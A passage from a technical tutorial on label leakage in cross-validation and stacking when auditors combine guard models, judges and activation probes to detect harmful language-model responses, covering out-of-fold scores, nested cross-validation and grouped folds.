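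An earlier version of the paper, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), extends the remedy to larger folds. The auditor stratifies as well as possible, then removes just enough training items to eliminate the remaining differences in class balance between training sets. With 12 harmful responses among 800 and five folds, removing one response from each training set leaves 9 harmful and 630 safe responses in each.

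The same version warns against the seemingly simpler fix of rescaling the held-out scores using the model's scores on its training data. This worked for logistic regression, but not for a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest item. That classifier can only output 0 or 1, and rescaling breaks the resulting ties in favour of the correct label. On random data, the classifier's AUC after rescaling was above 0.5 in every case and above 0.8 when one class was very rare.

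### A proof that out-of-fold scores are leakage-free

Mohammad (2026), in *CORE-STACK+*, a method for stacking image classifiers, offers a proof that seems to rule all this out. In the notation used earlier, the definition of a leakage-free table is that for every item i

s_i is independent of y_i, given the data outside i's fold

No useful base model could satisfy this definition as written, because a good score depends on the text of the response, and the text predicts the label. The definition makes sense if the text x_i is also given, and the proof is then short. The score is computed from x_i and the other folds alone, so once those are known, y_i can't change it.

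The base-rate model passes this test. If ten of the other 99 responses are harmful, the hundredth response's score is 10/99 whether it is labeled safe or harmful. The model also passes the flipping test from the previous section, because changing one response's label from safe to harmful doesn't change that response's score. It raises each of the other 99 scores by 1/99.

Mohammad derives from this that out-of-fold estimates of a base model's error are unbiased. That holds for errors measured one item at a time and then averaged, such as squared error, but the proof doesn't cover the pooled AUC, which compares items in pairs, often from different folds. When a harmful response i and a safe response j are in different folds, the model that scores i was trained on j's safe label but not i's label, and the model that scores j was trained on i's harmful label but not j's label. Other things being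 equal, the safe response j therefore gets the higher score.

A second stage also uses many rows together. For the base-rate model under leave-one-out, the two formulas above combine into

y_i = S − (N − 1)·s_i

A single score gives no information about its label without S. But S is fixed once the auditor has collected the data, and a second stage that sees all the rows can find the cut-off between the two values, which is equivalent to learning S. The proof avoids this problem because it never considers the whole table at once. It takes different data as given for each row, including y_j for row i and y_i for row j.

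So Mohammad's result and Perlich and Świrszcz's example are both correct, and the proof uses "leakage-free" more narrowly than a reader might expect. This difference hardly matters in Mohammad's own experiments, because the second stage trains on about 25,000 rows.

The guarantee that van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard proved for the Super Learner is compatible with both. The last term of the bound is proportional to K log n / n. Under leave-one-out, K equals n, so this term is proportional to log n and the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

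### Stacked overfitting in AutoGluon

The developers of AutoGluon, the machine-learning library whose fold models came up earlier, have seen a similar failure in practice, which they call *stacked overfitting*. AutoGluon's *TabularPredictor.fit*, the reference page for the library's training function, warns that it can make stacking fail drastically and produce unreliable validation scores. The page doesn't give a cause. The leak described above is a likely one, though a flexible second stage can also fit noise.

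AutoGluon is more exposed to this leak than a logistic regression on three scores would be. By default, its second layer uses the same kinds of model as its first, including boosted trees and neural networks, and trains them on the original inputs along with the out-of-fold scores. Such models can reverse a score for some items but not others. The original inputs could also help them find groups, like the weapons responses, in which the leak is strong.

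The library's check for this is called *dynamic stacking*. It runs before the main training:

1. AutoGluon sets aside one ninth of the training data.
2. It builds the whole stack on the rest, using a quarter of the time limit.
3. It uses the stack's predictions on the held-out ninth to look for stacked overfitting.
4. If it finds any, it turns stacking off.
5. It trains the final system on all the data in the remaining time.

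The check works because the held-out ninth was in none of the folds. A stack that beats its base models on out-of-fold scores but loses to them on the holdout has learned something that doesn't carry over to new data, whatever the cause. The user can also replace the single holdout with repeated cross-validation of the whole system.

AutoGluon's *Version 1.0.0* release notes attribute most of that version's improvement to dynamic stacking and a new set of default model settings. With both changes, version 1.0 beat version 0.8 in 75% of comparisons. The notes don't separate the effects of the two changes, so they can't show how often stacked overfitting occurs.

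AutoGluon recommends five to ten folds and warns that more can harm the results through overfitting, which fits the analysis above. It also suggests repeating the folds to improve predictions further, especially on small datasets with stacking turned on, because this reduces variance. That advice holds for scores with real signal, but for a base model with none, repeating the folds lowered the AUC from 0.34 to 0.02 in the table.

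### When it matters in an audit, and what to do

When an auditor stacks a guard model, a judge and a probe, only the probe's scores can leak the labels in this way, because the probe is the only one the auditor trains on them.

The size of the leak in the probe's column depends mainly on S, the number of harmful responses. Holding out one harmful response lowers the base rate the probe learns by about 1/S on the log-odds scale. Suppose the probe's true AUC is 0.85 and its log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. If holding out a label affects only the probe's constant, the pooled AUC falls to about 0.849 with 160 harmful responses among 800, a drop small enough for an auditor to ignore. With ten harmful responses it falls to about 0.833, a drop still much smaller than the sampling error.

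A regression also can't exploit the leak in a good probe, because it has one weight per column and would have to reverse the real signal too. It just gives the probe slightly too little weight. The leak is dangerous when a trained base model has almost no skill, such as a probe on an uninformative layer. Its scores may contain little except the leak, so the regression can give them a negative weight and appear to improve. An auditor who adds twenty probes from different layers in the hope that some will help runs this risk.

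Requiring the weights to be zero or positive is probably the best protection for a small audit. The worthless probe then gets a weight near zero, and no labels are taken away from training. The auditor must decide in advance whether each score should rise or fall with harmfulness, and reverse those that should fall, such as a judge's grade for how well a response refuses a harmful request. The constraint also rules out some useful negative weights, such as those that help one base model correct another's mistakes. It can't be applied to tree-based second stages, which are safer to avoid when there are few harmful responses.

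One could also reject any trained base model whose pooled AUC is below 0.5. This catches extreme cases, but with ten harmful responses among 800, the AUC of an uninformative score has a standard deviation of about 0.09. A pooled AUC of 0.40 could therefore result from either the leak or chance, and a leaking score could land above 0.5 by chance. Comparing the pooled AUC with the fold-averaged AUC is more informative, since the leak lowers the pooled AUC much more. This comparison only works if every fold contains at least one harmful response. Reporting the fold-averaged AUC also doesn't fix the second stage, which still trains on the pooled table.

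Using fewer folds weakens the leak. With ten harmful responses, the base-rate model's pooled AUC is about 0.44 for two folds, 0.34 for five and 0.26 for ten. But with two folds, each copy of the probe learns from only about five harmful responses, and the fold models are less like the final one, as discussed earlier. Five stratified folds seem a reasonable compromise when harmful responses are scarce, with an occasional training response removed if the numbers don't divide evenly. When there are hundreds of harmful responses, the auditor can choose the number of folds for other reasons.

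Fresh data is the only remedy that doesn't require knowing how the leak works. In blending, described earlier, the labels in the second stage's batch haven't influenced any of that batch's scores, but the auditor has to find enough harmful responses for both batches. AutoGluon's default holdout of one ninth would contain about one of the ten harmful responses on average, and a ninth chosen at random would contain none of them about 30% of the time. One harmful response isn't enough to tell whether a stack has overfitted. When harmful responses are this scarce, an auditor may do better to skip the second stage and average the scores with weights fixed in advance.

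## Testing the whole stack on data no part of it has seen

An auditor can train a second stage on out-of-fold scores, but shouldn't use the same table of scores to report the stack's accuracy. The table's labels have already shaped the stack, because the auditor fitted a regression to the table and may have compared several versions of it. A fair test needs responses whose labels played no part in fitting or choosing any part of the stack. The auditor can set aside a test set or use *nested cross-validation*, which rebuilds the whole stack several times and tests each rebuilt stack on responses that weren't used to build it.

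### Why the out-of-fold table flatters the stack

If the auditor fits the regression on 800 rows of out-of-fold scores and measures its accuracy on the same rows, the regression's predictions are in-sample even though the base models' scores are out-of-fold. This inflates the accuracy estimate only slightly for a regression with three weights and a constant, because df/n, the rough measure used earlier, is only 4/800. An unpruned decision tree used in place of the regression could classify all 800 rows correctly and still do badly on new responses.

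Cross-validating the second stage on the table removes most of this problem. The leak described in the previous section remains, but it matters mainly when harmful responses are scarce. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, a large study of public datasets, Roth (2026) predicted that stacking on out-of-fold scores would inflate results, but the measured difference was small and in the opposite direction.

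Choosing among many second stages is more dangerous. Suppose an auditor tries 20 versions that all have a true AUC of 0.85. With 160 harmful and 640 safe responses, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.02. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 estimates would average about 0.89. But the versions share the same rows, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.75, the highest estimate would average about 0.87. At the same correlation, it would average about 0.92 if only ten of the 800 responses were harmful.

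*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) gives a formula for the probability that the best-looking of k settings has an overly optimistic estimate. If the settings are equally good and their estimates err independently, each as likely to be too high as too low, this probability is 1 − (1/2)^k, or 97% for five settings.

### Nested cross-validation, step by step

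The statistician Mervyn Stone called the idea "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice" in the 1970s. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (2014) points out that Varma and Simon's nested cross-validation is the same method. Nested cross-validation works as follows for a stack with three trained base models and 1,000 labelled responses, 200 of them harmful.

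1. Split the responses into five outer folds of 200, each with 40 harmful responses. Keep near-copies in the same fold.
2. Set one outer fold aside. The other 800 responses are the outer training data.
3. Split those 800 into five inner folds and build the table of out-of-fold scores as before. With three base models, this takes 15 fits.
4. Use only the inner folds to make every choice, such as the probe's layer, the kind of second stage and the threshold.
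5. Fit the second stage on the 800 rows of the table.
6. Refit the three base models on all 800 responses.
7. Run the finished stack on the outer fold and record its probabilities and verdicts.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 for the other four outer folds.
9. Calculate the miss rate and false alarm rate from all 1,000 recorded verdicts. Calculate the AUC within each outer fold and average the five values, since the folds' probabilities come from different stacks.

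This takes 5 × (15 + 3) = 90 base-model fits and 5 second-stage fits. The auditor then builds a sixth stack for deployment by running steps 3 to 6 once more on all 1,000 responses, which takes another 18 base-model fits and one second-stage fit. Deploying whichever of the first five stacks did best on its outer fold, and reporting that fold's result, would bring back the selection problem.

The auditor may choose different layers or second stages in the five rounds. The result is still valid, because the test includes the selection procedure, but such differences show that the labels aren't enough to determine which option is best. Comparing more options also takes more fits. Ten layers require 5 × (10 × 5 + 1) = 255 probe fits, instead of 30 for one layer.

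*Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (Nikolaidis, Sachpekidis and colleagues, 2026) used this design to detect a heart-valve defect in ultrasound videos of 90 patients. The stack combined five video networks. There were three outer and three inner folds, so each outer round trained on 60 patients and tested on 30. A full run takes 3 × (15 + 5) = 60 network fits. The stack had an F1 of 0.907.

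Even this careful design has a small gap. Nikolaidis and colleagues used the inner folds of each outer training set to compare two ways of attaching a final layer to the networks, then used the better one in all three rounds. The three outer training sets together contain every patient, so each patient's label could have influenced the choice of the design tested on that patient. A single choice between two similar designs probably changed the result very little. Making the choice separately in each round would have closed the gap.

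### Nested cross-validation or a single test set

With a single test set, the auditor builds the stack once on 800 responses and tests it on the other 200. The table compares the two designs for a stack whose true miss rate is 25%.

| | Single test set | Nested cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model fits | 18 | 90, plus 18 for the final stack |
| Second-stage fits | 1 | 5, plus 1 for the final stack |
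| Harmful responses tested | 40 | 200 |
| Standard error of the miss rate | 6.8 points | 3.1 points or somewhat more |
| What the result describes | The classifier the auditor built | The average classifier the procedure builds from 800 responses |

The last row matters to an auditor who must vouch for a particular classifier. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that cross-validation can be almost uninformative about how one fitted model differs from the average. Their theorem covers ordinary least-squares regression with normally distributed noise. For a given set of inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. This is because the estimate depends only on the residuals (the gaps between the labels and the fitted values), while the true error depends only on the fitted coefficients, which are independent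 of the residuals in this model. Cross-validating on freshly drawn labels for the same inputs would therefore estimate the original model's error just as well.

The theorem doesn't carry over exactly to a stack. In simulations with logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the estimate and the fitted model's true error. The distinction also fades as the number of items grows relative to the number of inputs, so it hardly matters for a regression on three scores but could matter for a probe with thousands of activations.

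A test set measures the particular classifier only if the auditor does not change it after the test. If the auditor then retrains it on all 1,000 responses, the result again measures the training procedure.

The smaller standard error of nested cross-validation is also somewhat misleading. Each response is used for both training and testing, so errors in different folds are correlated, and the usual formulas don't account for this. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, with 90 items and 1,000 inputs, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. Bates and colleagues propose a correction that they also call nested cross-validation, although it estimates the interval's width and doesn't involve tuning. In their simulated classification tasks, the corrected intervals were 1.2 to 1.8 times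 as wide as the usual ones, and intervals from a single test set were about 2.2 times as wide. Cross-validation was therefore still more precise after the correction, but the correction required about 1,000 times as many model fits.

Roth tested a cruder interval that many people report, the mean of five fold results plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by √5. These nominal 95% intervals contained the AUC measured on a separate half of the data only 55% of the time. Part of the shortfall arose because the separate half was no larger than the half used for cross-validation. Its AUC was therefore about as noisy as the cross-validated estimate, and even perfect intervals would have contained it only about 83% of the time. Leaving out the division by √5 raised coverage to 87%. If the five AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.03, this change widens the interval from ±0.026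 to ±0.059.

Repeating the procedure with new random splits helps a little because averaging the results reduces the variation caused by any one split, but it doesn't add any harmful responses to the data. *Estimating misclassification error* (2012) recommends 10 to 30 repetitions, which for this stack would mean at least 900 base fits.

### Steps that belong inside the outer training data

Varma and Simon give the general rule that cross-validation is unbiased only if every part of training happens inside the loop. In a stack, many of those parts are hard to recognize as training.

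| Step | Risk if the auditor does it once on all the data | What to do in each outer round |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling scores or activations | Test responses shift the mean and spread, usually very little | Compute both from the outer training data |
| Selecting activations or a layer | Inputs survive because they match the test labels by chance | Repeat the selection from the beginning |
| Choosing a judge's prompt | The winning prompt may suit those particular responses | Choose from a fixed list, using the outer training data |
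| Calibration | The curve fits the test labels | Fit it on inner out-of-fold scores |
| Setting the threshold | The cut-off suits the test responses, so the error rates look too good | Set it on held-out predictions for the outer training data |
| Choosing the base models | Lucky models stay in the stack | Repeat the choice |
| Balancing the classes | The test data no longer have a realistic share of harm, or contain copies of training items | Balance only the data used for fitting |

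The same applies to choosing the second stage, the penalty on large weights, the moment to stop training and the random seed.

Balancing the classes is easy to get wrong because it seems like just preparation. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018), in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*, made a dataset of pure noise in which 5% of cases were positive. When they discarded negative cases before making the folds, every performance measure came out too high. When they discarded them only from the training folds, the results were close to the truth. The same mistake would badly distort an audit. If a stack misses 25% of harmful responses and flags 5% of harmless ones, about 94% of its flags are correct when half the responses are harmful, but only 44% are correct when 5% are harmful.

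Choices made by hand can't go inside the loop. A program can choose among ten fixed prompts afresh in each of five rounds, but an auditor who rewrites a judge's prompt after reading its mistakes can't forget them before the next round. For these choices, the auditor needs either a separate development batch or a single test set that nobody has read.

Here is a pipeline that uses out-of-fold scores correctly but still reports misleading results:

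```
layer  = layer whose probe has the best AUC on all 1,000 responses
table  = out_of_fold_scores(all 1,000 responses, layer)
for each candidate second stage:
    auc[candidate] = cross_validate(candidate, table)
best   = candidate with the highest auc
cutoff = threshold with 5% false alarms on the table
report auc[best] and the miss rate at cutoff
```

The layer, the second stage and the threshold all depend on labels that the auditor then uses for the test. The corrected version makes the same choices inside the outer loop:

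```
for each outer fold T:
    R      = all responses outside T
    layer  = layer whose probe has the best AUC in R's inner folds
    table  = out_of_fold_scores(R, layer)
    best   = second stage with the best cross-validated AUC on table
    cutoff = threshold with 5% false alarms on held-out rows of table
    fit best on table, and refit the base models on R
    record this stack's AUC and verdicts on T
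report the average AUC, and the error rates over all verdicts
```

Choosing the layer and filling the table from the same inner folds makes the winning probe look slightly better than it is, so the second stage may give it a little too much weight. That can make the stack slightly worse, but it can't inflate the reported result, because fold T wasn't used in any of these steps.

### How much the reported accuracy rises

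Selecting inputs outside the folds produces the most extreme results. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) studied diagnosing cancer from thousands of gene measurements on a small number of tumours. Researchers in that field often used all the samples to pick the most informative genes, then cross-validated only the classifier. Varma and Simon, summarising this and related work, report that this practice can give error rates close to zero even when the two classes don't differ.

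A probe could fail in the same way. Suppose each response has 4,096 activations that are independent noise. An auditor picks the 100 that correlate best with the labels across all 1,000 responses, then cross-validates a simple probe that adds them up with the appropriate signs. Each chosen activation has a chance correlation of only about 0.08 with the labels, but the correlation is also present in the held-out folds because they were used in the selection. Adding up 100 such activations would give a cross-validated AUC of about 0.93, although the probe is useless. Real activations correlate with one another, so the effect would usually be smaller.

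Tuning a few settings does less damage, though Varma and Simon found a large effect on very small datasets. They simulated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 samples, each with 6,000 meaningless features, so the true error of any classifier was 50%. For each dataset, they chose the settings with the lowest cross-validated error and recorded that error.

| Classifier | Settings tuned | Average reported error | True error |
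|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 1 | 37.8% | 50% |
| Support vector machine | 2 | 41.7% | 50% |

For both classifiers, the reported error was more than 20 points too low in over a fifth of the datasets. Nested cross-validation of the first classifier gave an average error of 54.2%, which is slightly too high. The outer loop left out one sample at a time, so the base-rate artefact from the previous section is a more likely cause of the excess than the smaller training set. Varma and Simon attribute the excess to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but more data can't help a classifier when there is nothing to learn.

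On real data, the bias is usually much smaller. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned two settings of a classifier on 13 standard benchmarks, either once on all the data or separately in each fold. Tuning once made the error rate look lower on all 13, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant on 11. On one benchmark, the apparent error rate was 3.74% instead of 4.28%, a reduction of about an eighth.

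These biases are often as large as the real differences between good classifiers, and they affect some methods more than others. Cawley and Talbot found that a related shortcut helped most when the tuning was least reliable. An auditor comparing two stacks this way might therefore prefer one only because it has more settings to tune. Tuning many settings can also make the classifier worse. On a heart-disease benchmark, a version with a separate setting for every input had a better cross-validation score than the simpler version, but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simpler one.

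Neunhoeffer and Sternberg reanalysed a published model of civil-war onset whose creators had tuned it by cross-validation and then reported its performance on the training data. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.43 on those data and 0.07 on later years. Some of that drop may reflect changes in the causes of war, but most of the 0.43 probably came from testing on the training data.

Such errors are common. According to Roth, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed the scientific literature in 2023 and found that leakage had invalidated the results of 294 papers in 17 fields. By mid-2024, their running list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The list doesn't show how large each error was, or what share of all papers have the problem, since nobody has checked the rest.

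### Comparing leakage types across 2,047 datasets

Roth measured the size of each kind of leak on the same data. The study uses 2,047 public datasets, each a table of numbers or categories with two classes to predict. The median dataset has 1,901 rows and 18 columns. For each dataset, Roth ran a correct five-fold cross-validation and a second version with the same folds and one deliberate flaw, then compared their AUCs. Most of the 29 experiments use logistic regression and random forests. Roth also assigned half the datasets to a confirmation set, and all the testable effects recurred there.

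| Flaw | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling on all the data | 0.000 |
| Calibrating on all the data | +0.001 |
| Compressing the inputs (principal components) on all the data | +0.001 |
| Scaling, encoding and compressing on all the data | −0.007 |
| Using test data to decide when to stop training | +0.008 |
| Using test data to choose an algorithm | +0.013 |
| Replacing categories with their average label, test rows included | +0.021 |
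| Keeping the best of ten configurations on the test data | +0.040 |
| Keeping the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 or +0.016 |
| Copying 10% of test rows into the training data | +0.013 to +0.026 |
| Duplicating rare-class rows before the split (2,000 rows) | +0.069 |
| Using random folds on data that change over time | +0.023 |

Scaling before the split made no measurable difference here, although textbooks warn about it most. Choosing configurations on the test data raised the AUC in 92% of datasets. Selecting input columns before the split raised the AUC by an average of 0.001 in ordinary datasets, but by 0.018, and up to 0.10, in 49 datasets with more than one column for every ten rows. Changing the performance measure reversed the ranking of two classifiers in 31 of 100 datasets, so an auditor should also choose the measure in advance.

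The broad ranking is more convincing than some of the individual figures. In the configuration experiment, the flawed version kept the best of ten configurations while the clean version picked one at random, so part of the gain comes from a classifier that really is better. With only one configuration to choose from, the two versions should have matched, but the flawed one scored 0.021 lower. A gap that large, averaged over 2,047 datasets, can't be chance, although Roth attributes it to noise. The gain from choosing an algorithm was +0.013 with eleven candidates and also with one. Choosing from one candidate involves no selection, so something else must have caused the gain in that case.

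The two figures for random seeds come from separate experiments, and Roth doesn't reconcile them. Roth uses the larger one to estimate that noise accounts for about 90% of the gain from choosing configurations at the typical dataset size, but the smaller one would put the share at about 40%. Roth develops software meant to prevent such leaks and hasn't yet released the raw results, so an independent replication would be valuable.

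A probe used to audit a language model may have five activations for every labelled response, while the median dataset in the study has about 100 rows for every column. Selecting activations is therefore probably much riskier than the average for these datasets suggests. The study also includes no text, neural networks or judge prompts, and no guard models whose training data the auditor can't inspect.

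AUC also doesn't reflect some of the errors that matter most in an audit. Calibration usually keeps the items in the same order, so it barely changes the AUC even if the probabilities are badly wrong. Choosing a threshold on the test data doesn't change the AUC, but it can make the miss rate look several points too low when there are only 40 harmful responses. The near-zero result for calibration therefore doesn't justify calibrating or setting thresholds outside the loop.

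### Whether nesting is worth the cost

An auditor with few settings to tune, or with plenty of data, may not need all 90 fits. Tuning only a few settings can still bias the estimate, though. Cawley and Talbot tuned only two and found a bias of more than one percentage point on one benchmark. On most of the others it was below 0.3 points, which would rarely change an audit's conclusion. If the auditor fixes every setting in advance and fits only a regression on three scores, ordinary cross-validation of the second stage is usually adequate, provided there are enough harmful responses.

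The argument from plenty of data is stronger. Roth repeated several experiments on samples of different sizes.

| Rows | Scaling on all the data | Best configuration | Best of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.005 | +0.115 | +0.137 |
| 200 | +0.002 | +0.068 | +0.084 |
| 1,000 | +0.001 | +0.048 | +0.056 |
| 2,000 | +0.001 | +0.053 | +0.059 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | +0.039 | +0.005 |

The last row comes from a different group of datasets, so the drop after 2,000 rows may partly reflect that change. Still, picking a lucky seed gains almost nothing with 10,000 rows. Roth attributes about 90% of the remaining gain from choosing a configuration to real differences between configurations rather than leakage.

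With that much data, a single test set is usually the better choice. If an auditor has 20,000 labelled responses and 4,000 are harmful, a test set of one fifth contains 800 harmful responses, and a miss rate of 25% has a standard error of 1.5 points. Nesting would reduce that to about 0.7 points, but few auditors need that precision. The miss rate is estimated only from harmful responses, so an auditor with just 100 of them among the 20,000 has a small dataset for this purpose. The same test set would contain 20 harmful responses, and the standard error would be nearly 10 points.

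The amount of computation also depends on which base models the auditor trains. A frozen guard model and a judge with a fixed prompt need to score each response only once, and the auditor can reuse those scores in every round. Nesting then adds only 30 fits of a linear probe, which take very little computation, so an auditor with few harmful responses has no good reason to skip it. Fine-tuning the guard model on the audit labels would add 30 training runs of a large language model, compared with six for a single test set. The auditor might then do better to spend the money on labelling more responses for one test set.

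## Near-copies and shared prompts across folds

The procedures so far treat labelled responses as unrelated, which is rarely true of audit data. An auditor may sample five responses to every prompt, paraphrase harmful examples to get more, or paste many requests into one jailbreak template. If a response is in the test fold and a near-copy of it is in the training folds, a base model can score well by memorizing the copy, without detecting harm.

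A *group* is a set of records that share an origin, such as the responses to one prompt, a prompt with its paraphrases and translations, the turns of one conversation, or synthetic examples made from one seed. Groups can also be split across folds in data about people. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) reports lower accuracy when siblings stay on the same side of the split.

The right grouping depends on what will be new when the classifier is in use. If the chatbot will receive new prompts, all responses to one prompt belong in the same fold. If the auditor will sample fresh responses to the same 200 prompts every week, it is fair to train the classifier on those prompts.

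An item can belong to several groups at once. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreak detectors, notes that the prompts in one released attack set share one underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes. A random split of that set mostly tests whether a detector recognises that request. The replacement set has 850 different requests in one attack template, so it tests detectors on new requests but not on a new template. The 12,536 recorded agent runs used for *DriftNet* (2026), a detector of hijacked AI agents, repeat mainly in their task templates, so the split keeps each template in a single part.

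### What a base model can memorise

Suppose the auditor's 1,000 pairs come from 200 prompts, with five responses to each, and a program deals them at random into five folds of 200. A held-out response has no sibling in the training folds only if its four siblings all landed in its own fold. The probability of that is

(199 × 198 × 197 × 196) / (999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ≈ 0.0015

so about 99.8% of held-out responses have at least one sibling in training. The average is 3.2 siblings, and 41% of responses have all four.

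This matters because harmful responses cluster by prompt. Suppose 120 of the prompts never lead to a harmful response, while each response to the other 80 has an even chance of being harmful. That gives about 200 harmful responses, as before. Now suppose a base model scores each held-out response using only its prompt, and the score is the share of training responses to that prompt that are harmful.

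Three quarters of the safe responses come from the 120 harmless prompts and score 0. A harmful response outranks these 94% of the time, counting ties as half, and outranks the other safe responses half the time. The AUC is therefore 0.75 × 0.94 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.83, but it is 0.5 on responses to new prompts.

A real probe can do some of this because the activations it reads depend on the prompt as well as the response. A linear classifier that reads thousands of activations can fit a separate adjustment for each of 200 prompts. Its scores would still count as out-of-fold, because the leak comes through the siblings' labels.

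### Grouped folds at every level of the stack

With *grouped folds*, the auditor assigns each group to a single fold. Each fold gets 40 prompts and all their responses, and the AUC of the prompt-recognising model drops to about 0.5. In a stack, the auditor has to use the same groups in three places.

| Folds that ignore the groups | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Base-model folds | The probe's scores look too good, so the second stage relies on it too much |
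| Second-stage folds | The comparison favours second stages that can pick out individual prompts |
| Outer test folds | The reported accuracy is too high for new prompts |

In the example, the prompt-recognising model is useless on new prompts, yet its AUC of 0.83 would be higher than that of a guard model that scores 0.80 without leakage. Grouping only the outer folds would reveal this problem but not fix it, because the inner folds could still share prompts.

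The same rule applies when a judge's prompt contains labelled examples. An auditor who drops those examples from the training table and the test data should also drop their near-copies and any other outputs generated from the same prompts.

Groups differ in size and in how many harmful responses they contain, so grouped folds can be badly unbalanced. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluated a prompt-injection detector with both ordinary and grouped folds and treated the gap between the two results as an estimate of leakage. Their first version used plain grouped folds, so the gap reflected unequal class shares as well as leakage. They then switched to a method that keeps groups together while balancing the classes as far as possible. Even this method cannot always put harmful responses in every fold. If they all come from three prompts, at least two of five folds will have none.

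Synthetic examples need a filter as well. Thapa and colleagues made five synthetic versions of each training photograph, keeping the sand boil itself pixel for pixel and repainting the scene around it. Every synthetic image carries the ID of its real parent. For each fold, the training set is then

real items outside the fold + synthetic items whose parents are outside the fold

Without the filter, a network could train on the same sand boil that it must later find in a held-out photograph. An auditor who paraphrases harmful responses, as Lee and colleagues did for their router, can use the same rule. A synthetic response that a language model wrote after reading three real ones has three parents, and the auditor should drop it from training whenever any of them is held out.

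### How much grouping changes the result

Several researchers have compared ordinary and grouped folds on classifiers that read a model's internal activations:

- Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, trained probes to detect a planted error in an earlier step of an arithmetic problem. Each of the 500 base problems had a clean version and one to three corrupted ones.
- Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned models on correct or incorrect answers, then trained probes to tell the two kinds of model apart. The same questions appeared in both classes.
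- Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, predicted whether a model had answered a question about a person correctly. The data held about three questions per person.
- Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe to detect a conflict between a text and what the model had learned in training. Each example came as a pair, one version with the conflict and one without.

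| Classifier | Group | Ordinary split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, five models | Base problem | AUC 0.991–0.997 | AUC 0.992–0.998 |
| Zolfaghari, most models | Question | AUC near 1 | Lower by under 0.007 |
| Tong and colleagues, neural network on activations | Person | AUC 0.90 | AUC 0.73–0.77 |
| Tong and colleagues, their own detector | Person | AUC 0.92 | AUC 0.91 |
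| Yen, one layer | Pair | Accuracy 0.24 | Accuracy 0.56 |

The direction of the error depends on whether siblings tend to share a label. Siblings in Yen's pairs never do, so a probe that memorizes the training half of a pair mislabels the test half, and its accuracy falls far below chance. Questions about one person probably tend to share a label, because a model with little information about someone will get several of them wrong.

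The near-perfect agreement that Goel and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that ordinary folds are safe in an audit. Every base problem had both clean and corrupted versions, so recognising the problem didn't reveal the label. An AUC of 0.99 also leaves almost no room for leakage to inflate the score. Neither condition holds when the task is hard and a prompt's responses are mostly safe or mostly harmful.

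The drop that Tong and colleagues measured is more worrying for an auditor, though its size is uncertain. They report a grouped AUC of 0.765 in their table and 0.730 in their text, for what seems to be the same comparison. The ordinary figure comes from single holdouts and the grouped one from five-fold cross-validation, but both test on a fifth of the data, so this difference in method probably explains little of the drop. Their own detector's performance barely changed. It compresses its inputs to 127 numbers and penalises large weights heavily, which leaves it less capacity to memorise people.

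A probe can rely on wording in ways that grouped folds don't detect. Zolfaghari's probes did well on held-out questions, but their AUC fell to near chance on paraphrases of those questions.

An auditor can measure directly how much a base model gains from siblings by giving each prompt's set of five labels to another prompt chosen at random, then refitting the model with ordinary folds. The text no longer predicts harm, so any AUC clearly above 0.5 comes from recognising prompts. Shuffling the labels row by row wouldn't work, because siblings would no longer share labels. Goehausen and Sousa use an even weaker check, comparing the detector's existing verdicts with shuffled labels and taking a chance-level result as confirmation that nothing leaked. That result is guaranteed whatever the leakage, since shuffled labels have no connection to the verdicts.

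Groups also affect the precision of a result without leakage. The standard error of 3.1 points given earlier for a 25% miss rate assumes that the 200 harmful responses are independent, but they come from only about 80 prompts. If the stack catches either all or none of the harmful responses to each prompt, the standard error is 5.3 points. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data many times, can account for this dependence by resampling whole groups. Yen resampled this way and got almost the same interval (0.866 to 0.939, against 0.863 to 0.940 without grouping), because the 67 positive items came from 63 different people.

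### Using test items without their labels

Grouped folds keep the labels of held-out groups out of training, but an auditor may still use the text of those groups. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) disclosed doing this in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They had models answer 5,694 safety-test prompts five times each. A classifier then predicted which of the prompts with no failures so far would fail at least once in a separate run of 150 responses.

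Each prompt contributed five training rows with identical inputs, so with ordinary folds the classifier could have scored a prompt using that prompt's own results. Broadwater and Broadwater held out whole groups of prompts with the same intent. For one model, the top-ranked tenth contained 2.54 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth would, and for another, 1.87 times as many.

Those results use only the text of each prompt and its *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In a fuller version, Broadwater and Broadwater also linked every prompt to its 20 nearest neighbours in the full pool. They computed 66 features from that network, such as how crowded a prompt's neighbourhood is. They call these features *transductive*, meaning that they are built partly from unlabelled test items.

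Whether this is leakage depends on the use. It is legitimate for ranking a fixed pool of prompts, because the text of every prompt is available from the start.

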